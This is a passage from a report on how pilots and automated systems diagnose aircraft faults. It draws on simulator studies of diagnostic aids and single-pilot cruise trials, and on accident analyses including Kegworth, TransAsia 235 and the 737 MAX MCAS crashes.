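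However, Besi also differed from Elsie in showing sensor readings as graphics, hiding inactive connections and placing the switches inside the system diagram. The experiment therefore cannot show how many of the 27 extra colour changes operators noticed because of the automatic diagnosis and how many because of the tidier screen.

Accuracy depended heavily on the number of malfunctions. A run counted as failed if the operator did not use all the proper checklists or left the switches in the wrong final position. Adding up the results for each scenario gives the following totals.

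| Malfunctions in the ascent | Failed runs with Elsie | Failed runs with Besi |
|---|---|---|
| One | 3 of 32 | 3 of 32 |
| Two | 12 of 24 | 4 of 24 |

With a single malfunction, Besi was faster but no more accurate. Its advantage appeared when a second malfunction came 55 to 90 seconds after the first, while the operator was still busy. Faster handling also makes it more likely that the crew will finish with one fault before another occurs.

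The exact failure rates are unreliable because they come from few runs. Two of the double-malfunction scenarios were identical, yet operators using Besi failed none of the four runs of one and three of the four runs of the other. The overall difference in failures between the designs was still statistically significant.

### When the aid is wrong or stops working

Hayashi and colleagues used two of their scenarios to test whether an otherwise helpful aid could do harm when its diagnosis was wrong. In both, a sensor falsely indicated that a switch had failed. HyDE could normally recognise a faulty sensor, so the researchers altered it to diagnose a switch fault that did not exist. Operators using Elsie faced the same false alarm without a computer diagnosis.

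Operators failed four of eight of these runs with Elsie and one of eight with Besi. In half of the runs, a real malfunction came before the false one, so some failures may have been unrelated to the false alarm. If the two designs were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 28% of the time. The result is therefore weak evidence that Besi was better here, and no evidence that the wrong diagnosis made operators do worse than they would have done without one.

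Besi's checklists may explain this. They often began with a single check that the computer's diagnosis matched what the operator could see, such as whether the voltage at a load was low. If the voltage is normal, the switch feeding that load is probably working, whatever its position sensor indicates. The operator then has independent evidence against the diagnosis. These scenarios did not include a wrong diagnosis that fitted all the visible readings, which would be much harder to reject.

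A study by Lorenz and colleagues examined what happens when the aid stops working altogether. Operators managed a simulated system that controlled the atmosphere in a spacecraft, with one of three levels of help:

- At the low level, a computerised guide helped them find the fault themselves.
- At the medium level, the computer diagnosed the fault and recommended a recovery, which the operator carried out.
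- At the high level, the computer diagnosed the fault and carried out the recovery, subject to the operator's approval or veto.

When the automation worked, it made diagnoses faster and more accurate and reduced the operators' workload. In the 10% of trials where it failed completely, the time taken to identify the fault increased more at the medium level of automation than at the high level, even though operators at the high level had the least to do with the system.

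The difference came from how people spent their time while the automation was working. At the medium level they carried out the recovery steps the computer recommended, while at the high level they did not have to and used the time to examine the fault. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that more automation can improve people's understanding of a fault, as long as the display makes the relevant information easy to gather.

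This result casts some doubt on the common advice to automate the analysis and leave the action to people. That arrangement resembles the medium level, where the operator risks merely carrying out the computer's instructions. The result also complicates Bainbridge's argument that automation leaves people unprepared to take over, although an experiment like this measures where people direct their attention and cannot show how skills fade over years.

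The operators also had good reason to keep checking the aid, because it failed in one trial out of ten, whereas an airline pilot might use a reliable system for years without seeing it fail. A complete failure is also easier to notice than a wrong diagnosis presented with confidence. Neither experiment tested what seems to be the most dangerous situation in service, a plausible wrong diagnosis after a long run of correct ones.

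### A clear diagnosis and a pilot alone

In today's airliners, a pilot can also get help from the other pilot. Manufacturers have asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to consider extended minimum-crew operations, in which one pilot flies the cruise alone while the other rests. If a fault occurred during that time, the pilot flying would have to start dealing with it without a colleague to check the diagnosis or the action.

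*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) reports on tests that Dutch and German aerospace research centres ran for EASA in September 2024. Nine crews each flew two scenarios in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. In every run, the captain left the cockpit and the co-pilot flew alone until something went wrong, then pressed a button to call the captain back. The captain was then supposed to observe for 15 minutes without acting or joining in decisions, to represent recovery from sleep.

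The technical scenario was a flight over the North Atlantic from Munich to San Francisco. Ten minutes after the aircraft passed a set waypoint, one of its two hydraulic systems overheated. The Airbus alerting system, ECAM, displayed the fault and the steps for dealing with it, which included switching off that system's pumps. When the captain returned, the researchers triggered a low fluid level in the other hydraulic system. The aircraft now had almost no normal hydraulic power and depended on an electrical backup. The crew had to choose an airport while roughly midway between Scotland and Iceland, with poor weather on both sides.

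The co-pilots had little trouble with the diagnosis. ECAM had identified the faults clearly, and all nine followed its procedures without error, including switching off the correct pumps. Every crew also recognised that the first system might be usable again for the landing, which affected their choice of airport. Captains found it easy to catch up by recalling the alerts and reading the aircraft's status page, although some would have liked to know what the co-pilot had already done.

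Nine successes out of nine are encouraging but do not establish a low error rate. If lone pilots made a mistake in a quarter of such cases, a group of nine would still make none about 8% of the time. One co-pilot made a different kind of error when he accidentally disconnected the autopilot seconds after the first failure. He noticed because this set off another alarm, and he later blamed his high workload. Ratings of mental workload during the solo phase ranged from 0 to 10 on a ten-point scale, with a median of 7.9.

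### Decisions after the diagnosis

Choosing where to land was harder than finding the fault. The nine crews had the same aircraft and failures and were in much the same position, but they chose four different destinations: Keflavik, Shannon, Prestwick and London. Some variation is reasonable because the researchers designed every option to be imperfect, but the way the crews reached their decisions is more worrying.

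Across both scenarios, the co-pilot started a diversion in 8 of the 18 runs before the captain had returned and completed the recovery period. Four of those crews later corrected their first choice of airport. In the hydraulic scenario, three of the nine co-pilots decided to divert before the captain was back in the seat.

One co-pilot with the double hydraulic failure kept flying towards Iceland, away from the British airports, so that the captain could take part in the decision. The aircraft was displaying a red instruction to land as soon as possible, and Rutten and colleagues call the delay questionable. However, several captains objected to starting a diversion without them, because they would remain responsible for what someone else had begun.

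The second scenario involved no technical fault. A passenger fell ill off Portugal. Reports from the cabin alternately raised and eased concern, while the weather at Lisbon worsened until the airport closed. One co-pilot chose Lisbon without realising that it had closed, and noticed the mistake himself when he explained his plan to the captain. Having to explain a plan to a second pilot can therefore expose an error, even when the second pilot knows nothing the first does not.

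In the hydraulic scenario, three crews calculated their landing distance without counting on reverse thrust, which redirects engine thrust to help slow the aircraft on the runway, even though the failures had not affected the reversers. This raised the required distance to more than 3,400 metres, which ruled out all the nearby airports and left London, about an hour further away. The extra margin on the runway may be worth having, but it would mean more time in the air with two failed hydraulic systems. Rutten and colleagues could not establish whether the crews had made this trade-off on purpose or had forgotten to select the reversers.

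Crews did the landing calculation on a tablet-like computer that was not connected to the aircraft's alerting system, so they had to enter the hydraulic failure by hand, and all of them did. Besi closed the same kind of gap between messages and checklists. The A350's diagnosis was already good, so the useful next step may be to transfer it to the landing calculation. Some airlines and aircraft types already have such a link. Pilots in the trial also asked for software that would suggest airports based on weather, runway length and the aircraft's failures.

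The trial's greatest weakness is that no crew flew the same scenarios with both pilots in the cockpit throughout. Several pilots thought that two people would have decided sooner, but the experiment could not test this. Two-pilot crews might also have disagreed about airports or left out the reversers. The failures may have been due as much to the difficulty of the scenarios as to having only one pilot.

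Other features probably made the solo phase easier than it would be in service. Crews knew that something would interrupt the captain's rest, and the captains had been awake in a briefing room or coffee bar. In the hydraulic scenario, six of the nine captains began helping before their 15 minutes were up, some by calculating landing distances. Pilots also credited the A350's automation, especially an autopilot that kept working after both hydraulic failures, and said older Airbus types would have been much harder to handle alone.

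### Waking up to an engine fire

Captains who have really been asleep may be in worse condition. People can be slow and disoriented just after waking, a state called sleep inertia. Rutten, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of Sleep Inertia”*, studied its effect on five crews in an Airbus A320 simulator. The crews arrived at 3 a.m., having slept less than four hours on average. This time the captain flew alone while the first officer slept in the cockpit.

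For three crews, an airport closure ended the rest period after 67 minutes, and an engine fire started three minutes later. The other two crews completed a two-and-a-half-hour solo segment, and the fire started 40 minutes after that segment ended, when any sleep inertia should have passed. The times below are measured from the start of the fire.

| Step | Rested crews (2) | Crews woken early (3) |
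|---|---|---|
| Press the engine fire button | 0.9 min | 1.0 min |
| Release the first extinguisher | 1.0 min | 1.2 min |
| Release the second extinguisher | 1.8 min | 2.0 min |
| Clear the fire warning from the display | 2.3 min | 6.1 min |

Both groups took about the same time on the urgent steps. The large gap in the last row comes mostly from one crew that needed 11 minutes for a step that is not time-critical. Even the rested crews took close to a minute to press the fire button after a clear warning, roughly double the 30 seconds assumed for a crew in the earlier deadline example. Both groups would have been too slow for a fault that had to be contained within half a minute.

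One of the crews woken early had a more serious problem than the averages show. The first officer judged himself unfit to act, so the captain did both pilots' tasks and checked his own work as well as he could. He completed the procedure but reported greater effort.

The experiment probably understates the risk from sleep inertia. The researchers recorded the interrupted sleep of two pilots, and both woke from the lightest stage. Waking from deep sleep may have stronger effects. The first officer was also already awake when the fire began, because of the airport closure. The researchers planned it that way because the captain might otherwise have dealt with the fire alone before the first officer was ready, which could easily happen in a real solo segment.

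The pilot at the controls also had trouble staying awake, and four of the five captains reported high fatigue while flying alone. The early start and a ban on caffeine and snacks probably contributed, so the proportion may differ on normal flights. Rutten and colleagues originally planned for ten crews to fly both versions of the scenario, but recruitment was difficult. They had two crews in one group and three in the other, so they did not attempt a statistical test.

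### Why the project could not show equal safety

The researchers combined both trials with interviews, a survey of pilots and reviews of earlier studies. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, conclude that extended minimum-crew operations cannot currently be shown to be as safe as flying with two pilots on duty. This is the contractors' conclusion and does not commit EASA. The report does not establish whether such operations would be more dangerous, because manufacturers had not given the researchers details of all the systems they intend to use.

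One obstacle is detecting when the lone pilot becomes incapacitated. In a 1971 simulation that the report cites, pilots took between 30 seconds and four minutes, and 90 seconds on average, to recognise subtle incapacitation in a colleague. The project found no sensor system that could match a colleague at detecting the range of possible symptoms. Tracking the pilot's inputs works poorly in cruise, when a healthy pilot may do nothing for a long time, and cabin crew who look in every 15 minutes would often be too late. If the incapacitation went undetected, only on-board automation could respond to a fault.

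Sleep inertia is another obstacle. Earlier studies suggest that it can last up to 35 minutes, and people judge their own recovery poorly. The A350 captains' behaviour suggests that pilots will ignore a fixed waiting period after waking in an emergency, and some faults leave no time for one. After a rapid loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, a person typically has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. The resting pilot would have to wake up, understand what had happened and put on an oxygen mask within that time.

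Cross-checking is the obstacle most closely related to diagnosis. A second pilot can question whether the first has understood the fault and is about to operate the right control. Rutten and colleagues think software could perform this check for some predictable tasks, but they found no replacement that covers every decision a crew may face. A lone pilot who has misunderstood a fault may repeat the mistake when checking their own work.

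The A350 report offers three ways to handle irreversible actions when one pilot is alone in the cockpit. The pilot could wait until the colleague has recovered, a computer could check the action before allowing it, or the computer could carry out the action itself, as in an automatic engine shutdown and fire extinction. The final report similarly assumes that suitable aircraft would start an emergency descent automatically if they detected a loss of cabin pressure. Taking one pilot out of the cockpit may thus require giving the automation more authority than it has with two.

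Automatic action of this kind depends on the aircraft recognising the fault. This was easy in the simulator trials, because an engine fire and two hydraulic failures each produced clear messages. The final report describes harder cases that the crews did not face. When smoke has no obvious source, pilots may have to switch off part of the electrical or air-conditioning system and watch whether the smoke changes, possibly while wearing masks and goggles. A fuel leak may first appear as an imbalance between tanks, without showing where the fuel is escaping. False position data from a spoofed GPS signal may trigger no alert, so detection then depends on the pilot's training and alertness.

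Pilots in the A350 trial also suggested testing less clear-cut failures. Several named unreliable airspeed, which they considered potentially critical but very unlikely on the A350 because of the redundancy in its speed calculation.

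## Accident reports in which the crew made the diagnosis

Crews in most of the simulator trials received a clear message identifying the fault. Crews in real emergencies have sometimes had less information, or have misread the information they had. Investigators' reports describe in detail how these crews reached their conclusions.

### Kegworth: 19 seconds to the wrong engine

On the evening of 8 January 1989, a British Midland Boeing 737-400 was climbing out of London Heathrow towards Belfast when part of a fan blade broke off in its left engine. The crew shut down the healthy right engine and crashed beside a motorway near Kegworth, just short of the runway at East Midlands Airport. Of the 126 people on board, 47 died. Trimble (1990) used the flight recorders to reconstruct the sequence for the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch in *Report on the accident to Boeing 737-400 G-OBME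 near Kegworth, Leicestershire*.

| Time since first vibration | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Vibration, shuddering and a smell of burning, but no warning light or sound |
| 8 s | The commander disconnects the autopilot and flies by hand |
| 19 s | He tells the first officer to throttle back; the first officer closes the right throttle |
| About 21 s | The shuddering stops |
| 43 s | The commander orders the shutdown, then delays it |
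| 2 min 7 s | The first officer cuts the fuel to the right engine |
| 7 min 23 s | The commander starts to review the symptoms; radio calls interrupt him |
| 14 min 58 s | The crew adds power on the left engine, and heavy vibration returns |
| 18 min 44 s | The left engine loses power 2.4 nautical miles from the runway |
| 19 min 38 s | The aircraft hits the ground |

The instruments indicated a fault in the left engine, while every reading for the right engine was steady. The left engine's fan speed dipped four times in 22 seconds, at one point from 99% to 74%, its exhaust temperature rose from 780 to 900 degrees, and its fuel flow became erratic. Its vibration indicator reached the top of the scale within two seconds and stayed there for about three minutes.

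When the commander asked which engine was causing the trouble, the first officer began to say "left" and then said "right". He could not remember afterwards what he had seen. Trimble suggests that he may have found the display hard to read or looked at it during a six-second lull between surges. The commander later explained that he had suspected the right engine because smoke seemed to be coming from the cabin, and he believed most of the cabin air came from that engine. On this model, some of it came from the left engine too. Trimble doubts that this reasoning had much influence in so short a time, and thinks it more likely that the commander provisionally accepted the first officer's answer, in which case only the first officer had made a diagnosis.

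The left engine had been surging, which means that the airflow through its compressor kept breaking down. By coincidence, the surging stopped just as the first officer closed the right throttle, which seemed to confirm the crew's diagnosis. It probably stopped because the crew had disconnected the autothrottle a moment earlier. The smell of burning later cleared as well. Trimble thinks the accident would probably not have happened if the shuddering had continued. With the right throttle closed, the pilots could also no longer check their diagnosis by comparing two engines running at similar power.

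They still had several chances to discover the error:

- The vibration indicator stayed at maximum, but its small lit pointer sat close to a more prominent display of the same colour. The commander knew older vibration monitors as unreliable, and neither pilot had practised using this one to diagnose a fault.
- Many passengers and three cabin attendants saw flames or sparks from the left engine. Some passengers were puzzled when the commander announced trouble with the right one, but nobody told the pilots. The attendants did not notice that he had said "right".
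- The commander began to go back over the evidence but did not resume after air traffic control interrupted him.

The crew acted within 19 seconds, although the fault left them more than 18 minutes to respond. They did not know they had that long, and the smell of fire was a good reason to hurry. But neither their training nor the operations manual called for such a quick shutdown, and they could reasonably have throttled back each engine in turn to find which one was faulty. Trimble also notes that nearly every engine problem in their simulator training had ended in a shutdown.

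The crew spoke to air traffic control and the airline's operations staff within the first two minutes, but neither helped with the diagnosis, since both knew only what the pilots told them. The calls helped get the aircraft to an airport quickly, but they also took time the pilots might have used to check the instruments again.

A computer could have identified the faulty engine using the sensors already fitted. The vibration monitor tracked the speed of each engine's shafts and filtered out vibration from other sources, which made it much more reliable than earlier types. It lacked only an alert, and Trimble concludes that the crew would probably not have made the error if the indicator had included a visual warning of which engine was vibrating, like those already on the Boeing 757 and some Airbus aircraft. Such a warning is only a limit check and would not have explained that a blade had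 broken, but the crew did not need to know that.

### TransAsia 235

On 4 February 2015 a TransAsia ATR 72-600, a twin-engined turboprop, crashed into the Keelung River in Taipei shortly after take-off. According to AIN's *TransAsia Crash Report Cites Pilot Error* (2016), Taiwanese investigators believe that an intermittent fault in a control unit on the right engine may have led the automatic take-off power system to feather that engine's propeller. Feathering turns the blades edge-on to the airflow, which minimises drag if the engine is dead but also stops the propeller from providing thrust.

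AVweb's *TransAsia ATR-72 Stalled After Engine Failure* reports that the captain then shut down the left engine, which was working, leaving the aircraft without thrust. The crew realised their mistake too late to recover, and the aircraft stalled (its wings lost most of their lift) while they were trying to restart an engine.

This crew had far less time than the one at Kegworth because the aircraft was low and had just left the runway. However, according to the summary in ASC (Taiwan)'s *Aviation Occurence Report ATR72 (GE235) Taipei Taiwan 4 Feb 2015, LOC* (2016), the first sign of the fault appeared before lift-off, when the correct response was to stop at low speed. The pilots could have made that decision without knowing which component had failed.

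Again, a second pilot was present but did not prevent the error. Investigators found that each pilot failed to get relevant information about the engines from the other, and that the pilot flying did not respond properly to what his colleague told him. A cross-check works only if a pilot who has doubts can stop the other from acting. The captain had a poor training record and had previously failed a simulator check, so this crew may not be typical.

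The automatic system had feathered the right propeller, so the aircraft's systems already had the information about which side had lost thrust. Measurements of engine torque and propeller speed would have confirmed it. Before the captain cut the fuel to an engine, a computer could have used this data to check whether that engine was the only one producing thrust and, if so, prompted for a second confirmation. This check does not require a diagnosis of the fault. The crew should be able to override it, since a pilot may have to shut down the last working engine if it is on fire and a runway is within reach.

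Finding the original cause would have been harder, because the fault was probably in a unit that the automation relied on. A program that used that unit's signal could have reported a failed engine when only the control signal was bad. But for the next minute or two, the pilots needed to know which side was producing thrust, and they could have learned that from either diagnosis.

### Jeju Air 2216

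On 29 December 2024 a Jeju Air passenger jet landed on its belly at Muan in South Korea and hit an embankment beyond the runway, killing 179 of the 181 people on board. People have cited it as another accident in which the crew shut down the wrong engine, but establishing that requires comparing recorded readings from both engines with the pilots' actions, as investigators did after the Kegworth accident.

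*Jeju Air jet in deadly crash moving up to 374 kilometers* (Paik, 2026) describes material about the landing itself that a member of parliament obtained from the investigation board and released. The aircraft was moving at about 374 km/h when it touched the runway. In simulations commissioned by the board, it slid to a stop with no deaths when the embankment holding a navigation antenna was absent. Police inquiries have had a similar focus, and 95.5 WSB's *South Korean police seek indictments of 7 transport ministry officials* (2026) concerns officials, not the crew.

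These facts mean that even a proven misdiagnosis would explain only part of the death toll, but they don't show which engine the pilots shut down or whether they chose wrongly. Without the engine readings, nobody can judge what an automatic diagnosis could have detected.

### Two emergencies that went beyond the checklists

In 2010, an engine on a Qantas A380 burst near Singapore as the aircraft climbed through 7,000 feet, and debris damaged the aircraft's structure and many of its systems. The ATSB found that the crew completed the required actions and returned safely to Changi Airport. They faced a great many alerts, but the aircraft could still fly, so they had time to work through the procedures before landing.

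Automation could have identified the burst engine at once from the engine's readings. It could also have proposed a single cause for the engine failure and the faults in the nearby wing, but only with something like the second model in Draphys, NASA's experimental diagnostic program, which records which parts are close enough to damage each other. It would have been less able to determine how bad the damage was. The second officer saw the fuel trail by going to look, but a computer cannot measure a hole where there is no sensor. Debris that cuts a cable can also make a working component appear to have failed.

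A camera could have shown the pilots the same thing without anyone leaving the cockpit. British investigators recommended cameras that would give crews an outside view of the aircraft after a Boeing 737 accident at Manchester in 1985, and Trimble described plans to test them after Kegworth. At Kegworth, on United flight 328 and on the Qantas flight, people in the cabin could see signs of damage that the pilots could not. This visual evidence is also useful for checking an automatic diagnosis because it doesn't depend on the engine sensors.

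In 2009, US Airways flight 1549 hit Canada geese soon after leaving New York's LaGuardia Airport and lost power in both engines. The crew had little to diagnose. The difficult question was where to land, and their altitude limited how long they had to decide. They landed on the Hudson River, and everyone survived.

After an airliner loses all thrust, a 30-second delay may put a runway out of reach. If the aircraft glides at 200 knots and sinks 1,500 feet a minute, it loses 750 feet and travels 1.7 nautical miles in that time. If it is heading away from the airport, it has to cover that distance again on the way back.

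Simulator flights can test whether an aircraft that lost thrust in both engines could have returned to the airport. Pilots who know the failure is coming can turn back immediately, so reaching the runway shows only what the aircraft can do. To test what a surprised crew could do, the simulation has to allow time for the pilots to recognise the loss of thrust, try to restore it and choose a place to land. A successful return after an immediate turn is therefore not evidence that the accident crew chose wrongly.

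Automation would probably help most by shortening the time the crew needs to decide. From the engine readings, it could detect within a second or two that both engines had lost thrust, and it could keep an up-to-date list of runways within gliding range. But it could not rule out an engine recovering, and it would need more than engine sensors to determine whether a stretch of river was clear of boats.

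### How often crews respond wrongly

Individual accidents cannot show how common such errors are. The largest attempt to find out is *Propulsion System Malfunction Plus Inappropriate Crew Response* (1998), a study by the American and European aerospace industry associations, AIA and AECMA. The FAA requested it after a Jetstream 31 turboprop crashed at Raleigh-Durham in 1994, killing 17 people. The pilot had apparently concluded that an engine had failed after seeing a light showing that a recovery function had activated.

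The study covers events in which one engine malfunctioned in a way the crew should have been able to handle, and the crew responded wrongly. It lists 79 such events for larger jets between 1959 and 1996.

| What the crew did | Events | Accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the take-off, usually too late | 30 | 16 |
| Lost control of the aircraft | 14 | 12 |
| Shut down or throttled back the good engine | 27 | 2 |
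| Other | 8 | 4 |

Choosing the wrong engine was a common error, but only two of the 27 cases ended in an accident, one of them fatal. A jet crew at altitude usually has time to notice the mistake and restart the engine. The symptoms in the fatal accident match those at Kegworth.

In 27 of the 30 late rejected take-offs, the crew made the wrong decision by trying to stop at or above V1, the speed from which pilots should continue. A more precise diagnosis of the engine fault could even distract a crew at that point. In some of the loss-of-control cases, the crew did not detect that an engine was slowly and quietly losing thrust while the autopilot compensated, and the aircraft became hard to recover.

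An engine surge was the main symptom in 63% of the events. At high power, a surge can sound like a shotgun fired ten feet away, and it may or may not mean that something has broken. Many simulators at the time reproduced neither the noise nor the vibration, and no rule required pilots to learn to recognise a surge. AIA/AECMA point out that flight engineers had to be trained to recognise malfunctions, and that it was unclear who took over that requirement when airlines stopped carrying flight engineers.

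The study offers less support than Trimble does for better displays. It found no clear evidence that the standard of engine warnings affected how likely crews were to respond wrongly. But it also found no research method that could measure such an effect, so the lack of evidence does little to weaken the case for a vibration alert.

For jets and turboprops together, the study counted about three accidents a year in normal service and two more in training. Accidents per departure had stayed roughly constant for years while engines became more reliable, so the study infers that crews had become more likely to respond wrongly to engine malfunctions. This is plausible, since pilots now see fewer real failures, but the reliability figures count engines shut down in flight, which would not show whether surges during take-off had also become rarer.

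The FAA's *Continued Airworthiness Assessment Methodology* (2021) contains a better measure of one kind of error. Analysts counted startling engine symptoms during the fast part of the take-off run in one large manufacturer's high-bypass jet fleet, whether or not the crew reacted wrongly. They then calculated how often crews rejected the take-off above V1.

| Period | Late rejected take-offs per startling symptom |
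|---|---|
| Peak in the mid-1980s | About 1 in 5 |
| Roughly 2000 to 2010 | About 1 in 500 |
| After about 2010 | About 1 in 100 |

Between the first two periods, the industry introduced new training on take-off decisions and engine malfunctions. If that training caused the whole improvement, it cut the error rate by a factor of a hundred without giving the automation any new authority. The error rate may have risen later because trained pilots retired and their replacements never saw the material. The analysts claim only that training probably contributed, because several initiatives overlapped and other things also changed. ATA and FAA's *Turbofan Engine Malfunction Recognition and Response* (2009) describes some of the follow-up work to the 1998 study, including training videos and more realistic simulator malfunctions.

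Crews went on making serious errors after 2000. The FAA update lists 43 of the most severe engine-related events from 2001 to 2012, and attributes ten at least partly to the crew's failure to recognise a malfunction or respond to it properly. In one, a turboprop crew shut down an engine after a fire warning. When the warning stayed on, they pulled the fire handle for the remaining engine. In another, a crash that killed 102 people, a jet lost power in one engine at take-off, and investigators could not explain why the other had been at idle.

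### The crews who leave no accident report

AIA/AECMA state that crews handle the vast majority of engine malfunctions properly, but do not give a number. Because those flights leave no accident to investigate, accident reports are a poor guide to how reliable crews are.

Accident reports alone cannot be used to work out how often crews misjudge engine malfunctions. Suppose crews face 10,000 malfunctions and misjudge 1% of them, and 7% of those errors lead to an accident, about the same share as in the wrong-engine cases above. There would be seven accident reports, each containing a crew error, although crews were right 9,900 times. If crews misjudged 5%, there would be 35 reports, again each containing an error. Calculating the error rate requires a count of all the malfunctions. The FAA figures include that count for late rejected take-offs, but this report has none for wrong-engine shutdowns.

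The true share of such errors that end in accidents is probably lower than 7%, because a crew that throttles back the wrong engine and corrects the mistake ten seconds later may never report it.

The successes are no more representative. Flight 1549 is on the FAA list because it lost all power, which counts as severe however well the crew performs. A flight that lost one engine and landed normally would not be included. Qantas 32 and flight 1549 show that crews can cope with extraordinary damage, but two famous cases are not enough to estimate how often they do.

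Hindsight also makes an imagined diagnostic computer look better, because investigators who have identified the broken blade at Kegworth can easily pick out the reading that would have saved the aircraft. A real system has to work on every other flight as well. Four weeks before the accident, pilots of the same 737 reported vibration of about 3 units on the five-unit scale, and they reported it again six days later. It came from the right engine, and mechanics who removed and inspected the fan blades found no damage. An alert set at 3 units would have given the crews of those earlier flights a reason to suspect the healthy engine, whereas one set at the top of the scale would not have gone off on those flights but would have identified the left engine on the night of the accident.

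## Accident reports in which automation acted on false data or gave up

Unlike at Kegworth, where the crew misread correct instruments, in other accidents the aircraft's data were wrong. The automation either moved the controls in response to the false data or handed control to the pilots. The crew then had to work out both what had failed and how the automation was responding.

Several of these accidents involve the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wing. If this angle grows too large, the wing stalls. Vanes on the aircraft's nose measure it by turning with the airflow. When a vane reads very high, the automation typically responds as if a stall were close, by shaking the control column, pushing the nose down, or both.

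### One vane on the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up at high angles of attack. Boeing countered this with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowers the nose by turning the horizontal stabiliser at the tail. In the original design, described in the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), MCAS could act when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted, and a high reading from one of the two angle-of-attack vanes was enough to trigger it. The pilots could stop or reverse it with the trim switches on their control wheels, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

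On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with its left angle-of-attack vane reading about 20 degrees higher than the right one. Mechanics had fitted the left vane the day before, and their installation test had not revealed the error.

| Time since lift-off | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 s before | The captain's control column starts to shake, warning of a stall |
| 4 s | The first officer reports that the airspeed readings disagree |
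| 32 s | He reports that the altitude readings disagree |
| 57 s | The captain asks for the memorised steps for unreliable airspeed; the first officer does not respond |
| 1 min 53 s | The flaps finish retracting, and the automation trims the nose down for 10 seconds |
| 2 min 1 s | The captain has the flaps extended again |
| 3 min 51 s | The first officer says he cannot find the airspeed checklist |
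| 4 min 47 s | With the flaps retracted once more, MCAS starts to act repeatedly |
| 10 min 8 s | The captain asks the first officer to take over |
| 11 min 14 s | The recording ends |

The crash killed all 189 people on board. During the flight, the column shook, the airspeeds and altitudes disagreed, a light indicated a problem with the pressure that gives the controls their feel, and the trim wheel kept turning. None of these symptoms identified the vane as the source. An alert for disagreement between the vanes was not available on the aircraft, and neither the flight manual nor the pilots' training mentioned MCAS. When the captain extended the flaps, he removed one of the conditions MCAS needed, but the crew had no way of knowing that and retracted the flaps about two minutes later.

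The first officer tried to find independent evidence by asking a controller for the aircraft's altitude and speed. The speed came from radar and was useful. The altitude on a controller's screen normally comes from the aircraft's own transponder, so the first officer could not use it to tell which altimeter was right.

The captain overrode MCAS more than 20 times in about six minutes, usually by trimming the nose up for several seconds after MCAS pushed it down. He then handed control to the first officer, apparently without explaining how much trimming the aircraft needed. The first officer trimmed for one to four seconds at a time, while MCAS ran for up to eight. Within about a minute he was pulling on the column with a force of 93 pounds and the aircraft was diving.

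Another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same false reading the previous evening and landed safely. They noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down, and the captain used the cutout switches to cut electrical power to the trim. He then switched it back on, saw the problem return almost immediately, and switched it off for good. He did not need to know that MCAS existed to run this diagnostic test. According to ThePrint, the crew took three minutes and 40 seconds to recognise what was happening and stop it.

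However, the crew did not pass on their diagnosis. After landing, they reported the airspeed, altitude and feel-pressure alerts, but not the shaking column or their use of the cutout switches. The cockpit recording of the next flight contains no discussion of the earlier trouble.

### A crew that found the right switch

In November 2018, before the second accident, the FAA gave pilots more information in an emergency directive, which described the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and instructed them to use the cutout switches and leave them off.

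On 10 March 2019, shortly after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa, its left angle-of-attack reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees above the right one. According to the NTSB's account, once the flaps were up, the automatic trim function MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds, and the captain only partly countered it. After a second push, the pilots discussed the stabilizer trim cutout switches and apparently used them.

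This was the prescribed action, but it left the stabiliser where it was, and the pilots had to keep pulling to hold the nose up. The engines were still at take-off thrust, and according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, the pilots eventually could not oppose the nose-down trim. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder shows two brief trim commands from the pilots, so the switches were probably back on. Five seconds later MCAS acted again. All 157 people on board died.

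Investigators disagreed about how much weight to give the crew's actions. Flightradar24 reports that the NTSB wanted the probable cause to include both the impact of a foreign object that damaged the vane and the airline's failure to prepare its crews for uncommanded trim. The BEA, France's accident investigation bureau, focused on what the pilots did before MCAS first acted. The BEA (2023) complains that its exchanges with the Ethiopian investigators did not lead to satisfactory changes to the report.

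The criticism of the crew is partly fair, since reducing thrust early would have kept the forces lower. But the pilots identified the right system and found the right switch within a few minutes of take-off, while the captain's column was shaking and the captain's display showed false airspeeds. Their diagnosis was not enough because the stabiliser had already moved.

### Four seconds on paper

MCAS got through certification with a single sensor largely because of what Boeing assumed pilots would do. Manufacturers classify the consequences of each possible system malfunction as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and the classification determines how reliable the system has to be. Boeing classified unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", meaning it might reduce control or add to the crew's workload but should not bring down the aircraft.

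That classification depended on a quick response. Pilots were supposed to recognise the failure within one second and react within three more, according to ThePrint. The crew that survived took 220 seconds to find and switch off the cause, 55 times as long. The comparison is a little unfair to Boeing, because that crew had been countering each push with their trim switches all along. But the crew of the accident flight took as long as eight seconds to do even that, ThePrint adds. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes the Indonesian investigators' conclusion that the response assumptions were incorrect and inconsistent with a "major" classification.

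Boeing used a simulator to test how pilots would react to MCAS moving the stabiliser. Its engineers reproduced the speed and duration of the movement, and the test pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and noticed the nose dropping. The engineers did not simulate the false vane reading that would cause the movement in practice, so the pilots had one problem with clear symptoms, without the stall warning and the airspeed and altitude alerts that would lead a crew in service to other checklists.

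The NTSB's main criticism in 2019 was that neither these tests nor Boeing's written safety analysis covered how the combined alerts would affect which procedure pilots chose. The crews on all three flights responded differently from one another and from what Boeing had assumed. Boeing's assumptions agreed with FAA guidance, under which manufacturers were to expect a pilot to act immediately to relieve heavy control forces. Other aircraft could therefore have the same problem, and the NTSB recommended that manufacturers recheck every design that relied on the same kind of response.

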